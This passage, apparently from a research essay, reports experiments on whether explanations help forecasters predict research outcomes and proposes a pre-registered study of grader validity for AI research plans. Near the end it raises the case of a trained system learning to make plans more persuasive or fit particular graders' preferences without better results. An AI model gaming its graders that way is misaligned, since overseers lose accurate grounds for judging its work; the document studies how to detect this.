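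In the other two settings, too, the agent's explanations weren't confirmed to make forecasts more accurate than a description alone. In the molecule experiments, a borrowed explanation reduced the gap between repeated forecasts by 59%, compared with 64% for the right one. This was a weak test of whether the explanations' content mattered, because the borrowed explanation was for the same change to the same task, with a different random starting point. In the simulated problems, the borrowed explanation was for a different change, and the right one led to more accurate forecasts on one of the two outcome measures. Even so, forecasts made with the right explanation weren't clearly more accurate than those made with no explanation.

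Simple baselines did about as well as the forecasters. In the experiments on tables of data, the forecasters' average error without an explanation was 0.0837, compared with 0.0834 for predicting no change every time. In the simulated problems, the agent predicted the direction of the effect in 111 cases and was right in 65, while always predicting an improvement would have been right in 64. The forecasters were also overconfident in the experiments on tables, where their 80% intervals contained the result only about half the time.

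A true explanation of a known mechanism helped the forecaster, but a false one raised its average error from 6.4 percentage points to 8.2. A grader who can't tell true explanations from false ones could therefore do worse by reading them. The experiments were small and used language models as forecasters, so human experts might get more from the explanations. But until someone shows that they do, a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a plan will work.

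### How to measure a grader's validity

Ning and colleagues' practice of recording forecasts first would also work for graders. For research plans, a test could go as follows:

1. Choose the outcome measure and the deadline before anyone grades a plan.
2. Have several graders independently score the reasoning in each plan and separately state the probability that it will succeed.
3. Record the scores and keep them from the people who carry out the plans.
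4. Choose plans to carry out at random from both the high-rated and the low-rated ones, and give them equal budgets.
5. Compare the grades with the results, and with what a simple baseline would have predicted.

If graders scored a plan's reasoning and separately stated its probability of success, researchers could test whether the reasoning score helps predict outcomes. Research on intelligence reports still lacks this kind of test. If the reasoning score predicts success only because graders give high marks to plans they already expect to work, it won't improve on predictions made from the stated probability alone.

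Carrying out some low-rated plans is the expensive part, but it avoids range restriction. The laboratory can run fewer of them than of the high-rated plans. Suppose it has 400 plans and carries out 100 from the better-rated half and 50 from the rest, chosen at random within each half. Counting each completed high-rated plan twice and each completed low-rated plan four times then gives an estimate for all 400.

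The baseline should include the success rate of earlier plans and simple facts such as the plan's cost and the system's record on similar tasks. If the graders don't predict outcomes better than this baseline, the laboratory could save their time. The laboratory could also give some graders a plan with an explanation taken from a different plan. If their scores match those of graders who saw the plan's own explanation, they are probably responding to the style of the explanation.

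A reliable test needs many plans. With simple random sampling, a study would need about 47 completed plans for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, about 194 for a correlation of 0.2, and about 780 for 0.1. No laboratory will run 194 five-year programmes to test graders. A laboratory could start with tasks that finish in days, or use first-year milestones, but graders who predict those results well may still predict five-year outcomes poorly.

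The choice of outcome can reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark of AI-written literature surveys in which one system scored 4.42 out of 5 for content and another scored 4.20. For how well the surveys answered questions about their topics, the first scored 1.97 out of 10 and the second 3.19. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that graders and experts can agree about which system is better on average but agree much less about individual answers. Training rewards individual answers, so a validity study should compare grades with results plan by plan.

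The laboratory should repeat the study after further training, using new plans from the updated system. Detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.28 would take about 230 completed plans at each stage. The laboratory should also compare average grades with average results, because making every plan equally more persuasive raises grades without changing the correlation. Having a separate group of graders, whose scores are never used in training, could show whether the system has learned the preferences of particular people. If both groups make the same mistake, the laboratory can detect it only from the results of carrying out the plans.
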